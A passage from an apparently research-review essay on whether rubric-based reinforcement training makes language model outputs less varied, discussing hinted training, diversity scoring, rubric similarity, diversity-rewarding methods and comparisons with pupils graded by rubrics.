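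Their variant adds hints to the prompt. At each step, the policy first answers without hints, and the judge's verdicts show which important criteria it keeps missing. The researchers put up to five of these criteria in the prompt and have the policy answer again. They keep only the hinted answers that score above the unhinted average, then train the policy to write such answers without the hint. Later, they drop the hints and continue with ordinary rubric training.

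Each version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote six responses to each of 32 creative-writing prompts. A DeepSeek model then compared the sets of six in pairs and rated the difference in variety from −3 to 3, where 1 means one set is slightly more varied. It rated each pair of sets in three random orders.

Hou and colleagues report that their method increased diversity by 5.8% over the untrained model. They write that ordinary rubric training made coherence and style worse. Readers can't tell from the 5.8% alone how ordinary training affected diversity, because the scoring is relative. The two sets' scores in each comparison add up to 1, so the three versions' scores always average 0.5, and a higher score for one version means a lower score for at least one other.

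The gain is also tiny. Under the scoring formula, 5.8% corresponds to a difference of about 0.17 between the two versions' average ratings, or a sixth of the step labelled "slightly more diverse". With 32 prompts and one judge model, this difference could easily be noise.

More importantly, the judge rated variety of wording, organisation, viewpoint, tone and imagery, and was told not to expect different plots or themes. It could have rated six stories in which a gladiator mourns a dead brother as highly varied if one was a letter and another began at the end. Those instructions are sensible when the prompt dictates the plot, but the result does not show whether rubric training makes a model's *ideas* more alike.

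Another clue comes from a larger, 14-billion-parameter version of the model. Its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words, rose from 0.9 to 3.5 during training on writing prompts with hints. After the hints stopped, entropy settled at about 1.5, still higher than under ordinary rubric training. So ordinary training left the model with a narrower choice of words than training with hints did, but this doesn't show that ordinary training made the choice narrower than it was at the start.

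Ordinary rubric training didn't clearly improve this larger model's creative writing either. The model scored 64.9 before training and 71.0 after training with hints. The abstract reports that training with hints scored 6.0 points higher than ordinary rubric training, which implies a score of about 65 for ordinary training.

The effect of rubric training on quality differs so much between fields that its effect on variety may also differ. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how appropriate a model's answers were before and after rubric training. The score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general conversation, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not establish why, but one possibility it mentions is that models integrate new material into a piece of writing but only append it to a medical answer.

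In medicine, there is at least indirect evidence of narrowing. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained came to meet more of the criteria that reward an answer for including something. If more answers to the same question contain the same points, they are more alike in that respect, just as the creatures Smith's students made became more alike when more of them had tails. Mahmoud's figures don't show whether the rest of each answer also became more uniform.

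### When the rubrics themselves are alike

A state testing programme usually scores everybody's essays with one rubric, while developers of language models tend to write a new rubric for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) concludes that effective training needs prompt-specific criteria because they better capture the prompt's context and the usual mistakes.

Language models write most of these rubrics, however, and may reuse the same few ideas. If every medical rubric requires a disclaimer and a list of warning signs, the policy is in effect trained on one general rubric. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*InfiMed-ORBIT*, 2026) try to avoid such templates when training a medical model. For each new consultation, they search a database for similar cases and relevant criteria written by physicians, and give both to the model that writes the rubric. The criteria should then depend on the case,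 though the model could easily copy its examples if it is shown the same few too often.

*RubricRM* (2026) measured the textual similarity of rubrics that a model wrote to grade images. Similarity averaged 0.763 among rubrics written repeatedly for the same instruction and 0.563 among rubrics for different types of instruction, so the criteria clearly adapt to the instruction. It is harder to say whether 0.563 is high because, as in the hivemind study, there is no baseline.

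Developers may even choose uniformity. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a rubric-writing model with two optimisation methods. The methods earned almost identical rewards, but one produced more varied rubrics. The researchers chose the less varied one because they wanted stable criteria that agreed with people's preferences, and it matched those preferences better (65.7% against 62.0%). That choice is reasonable for a grader, but the result also shows that two training runs with nearly the same reward can differ in variety, and a developer who tracks only the reward won't notice.

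Some developers change the rubric during training to keep the policy from converging on one way of satisfying it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers as training proceeds and adds criteria for whatever the existing ones missed. It reports improvements of up to eight percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between the policy's answers, and the judge then rescores the same answers before the policy learns from them.

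These methods aim at better answers, but they could either increase or reduce variety. A policy that has learned one formula will have to change it when the criteria change. But once every answer in a group scores the same, ordinary rubric training stops updating the policy on that prompt, and whatever variety is left can survive. An evolving rubric adds criteria that separate those answers, and training then rewards some of them over others. *InfiMed-ORBIT* similarly removes criteria that the policy nearly always meets and skips groups of answers with nearly equal scores. It also raises the temperature between stages of training so that the policy tries less likely answers again.

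### Asking for variety and rewarding it

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. With Verbalized Sampling, a user might ask a model for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each, instead of a single joke. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the diversity of models' answers. The rare metaphors for time were already in the models, so a different prompt could bring them out without retraining.

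Asking for probabilities may contribute little to Verbalized Sampling's effect on diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared the method with asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's lists of up to 100 answers covered 92.8% of the valid answers when it was asked only for answers, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities (93.8% against 92.4%).

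Prompting helps only users who know to ask, so researchers have also tried changing the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how common that answer is in its group. Suppose eight equally good answers each have a reward of 1, and six are lists and two are letters. The lists' rewards become 1 / (6/8) = 1.33 and the letters' become 1 / (2/8) = 4, so training favours letters until they are as common as lists. In theory, the model ends up producing each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward.

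This requires deciding which answers count as the same. That is easy when the outcome is a molecule or a position on a grid, but two essays are never identical. Shekhawat and colleagues therefore use embeddings and reduce an answer's reward according to how many others lie close to it. In their simulation, the policy then put between 24% and 26% of its probability on each of the four peaks. Its average reward was lower than that of the collapsed policy (4.59 compared with 6.96) because it also stopped at spots further from the tops of the peaks.

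This drawback could be serious for rubric rewards. A policy that answers in proportion to reward would write the four styles of smoking advice almost equally often, as intended. But if a fifth, poor kind of answer earned 0.5 in partial credit, it would have 0.5 of the 3.9 total reward and make up about 13% of the policy's answers. To prevent this, a developer would first have to set the reward for unacceptable answers to zero.

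*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other approaches. For example, DivPO picks answers that are both good and rare as training examples, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*, propose a formula that gives credit for surprise only when an answer does what the task requires. Theirs is a test, in which models fill in blanks in a story, but the formula could also serve as a reward:

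score = how well the answer meets the constraint × (1 + surprise)

An answer that breaks the constraint scores zero however surprising it is, and one that meets the constraint gets the basic score even if it is dull. An ordinary rubric with a row for originality would still give points for originality to an answer that failed elsewhere. The constraint is hard to judge, however. The models that Zou and Xu used as judges agreed poorly, scoring 0.27 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and a simpler scale made almost no difference. A policy could also learn one surprising answer and give it every time, so rewards for surprise have to compare the policy's answers with each other as well as with what other models would write.

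### Credit for meeting any one criterion

All these methods protect variety by adding something to the reward. It may be simpler to stop the rubric from penalising variety. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI tutors handle upset or uncooperative students, does this. Its criteria come from case studies of what worked with real students, and, unusually, a response succeeds if it meets *at least one* of them. The designers worried that requiring several would favour broad, abstract responses over ones that clearly apply a single approach.

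Suppose a pupil refuses to start a worksheet, and the three criteria are offering a choice of tasks, breaking the work into smaller steps, and acknowledging the pupil's frustration. Under an ordinary rubric with equal weights, a response that does one of these scores 0.33 and a response that does all three scores 1.0. Training would soon produce tutors that always do all three. Under the any-one rule, the three responses that do one thing each and the response that does all three would all score 1.0. By the formula for the ideal policy, training would not change how common these four are relative to each other, and would make only the responses that do none of the three less common.

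The rule has so far been used only to score a test, and it would have weaknesses as a reward. A lenient judge would give full marks to a response that only vaguely addresses one criterion, and the policy would get no more reward for improving on it. The rule also doesn't suit requirements that must all be met. An answer about chest pain, for example, should both give a safe dose and say when to call an ambulance. A developer could make such requirements mandatory and apply the any-one rule to the rest. Even then, the policy could drift towards the most common of the equally rewarded approaches, as Sinha's equation predicts.

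Another option is to write criteria that different arguments and structures can meet. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe what a good response to each writing task must achieve, and separate this from matters of style that the writer may decide. The method raised a small model's score on a writing test from 0.681 to 0.863, a large gain in rated quality, but the score doesn't show whether the freedom in the criteria made the writing more varied. The model being trained is also given the rubric before it writes, as pupils often are.

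### How models differ from students

Rubrics put far more pressure on a model than on a pupil. A pupil may have a few dozen essays graded in a year, and also writes to friends, reads books and has opinions to express. Hou and colleagues' training data included 17,444 writing prompts. With eight answers to each, a single pass would produce nearly 140,000 graded answers, each shifting the model slightly towards what the judge rewards. A bias in the grading too small for a pupil to notice could add up over that many answers.

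A class also varies because its pupils have different habits, which a single model lacks. For example, four pupils might each write in a different favourite style 70% of the time and in each of the other three styles 10% of the time. Across the class, the four styles are equally common, as they would be for a model that gave each a probability of 0.25. If a rubric then favours one style by 0.2, with β at 0.1, and the pupils respond according to the formula, their different habits preserve some of the variety. The effective number of styles falls from 4 to about 3.2 for the class and to about 2.5 for the model.

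The model's narrowness then carries over into the writing of people who use it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* mentions a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Another study from the same year found that people wrote less varied essays with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Each writer may be pleased with their own work and be unable to tell that it resembles other people's.

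Writing a separate rubric for each prompt changes where narrowing is likely to appear. The main-street rubric requires "a clear claim", which thirty pupils can satisfy with thirty different claims. A rubric for a question about a sprained ankle may require ice, elevation and a particular warning, so every good answer contains all three. A model trained on such rubrics could therefore be more varied across different questions than a pupil who writes everything to one formula, but less varied when many people ask the same question. That similarity is mostly desirable for a sprained ankle, because the advice ought to be the same, but it would be a loss for requests to name a café or plan a short story.

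Narrowing is also much easier to study in models than in pupils. A teacher can't ask a pupil to forget the rubric and write the essay again, but a developer can keep a copy of the model from before training and have both versions answer the same questions as many times as needed. Ideally, these would include both questions the model trained on and new ones. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* uses the increased similarity of a model's reasoning to detect which problems it trained on, so narrowing may be stronger on those problems than on others. If the trained model's answers are too alike, the developer can return to an earlier version, change the rubric and train again.
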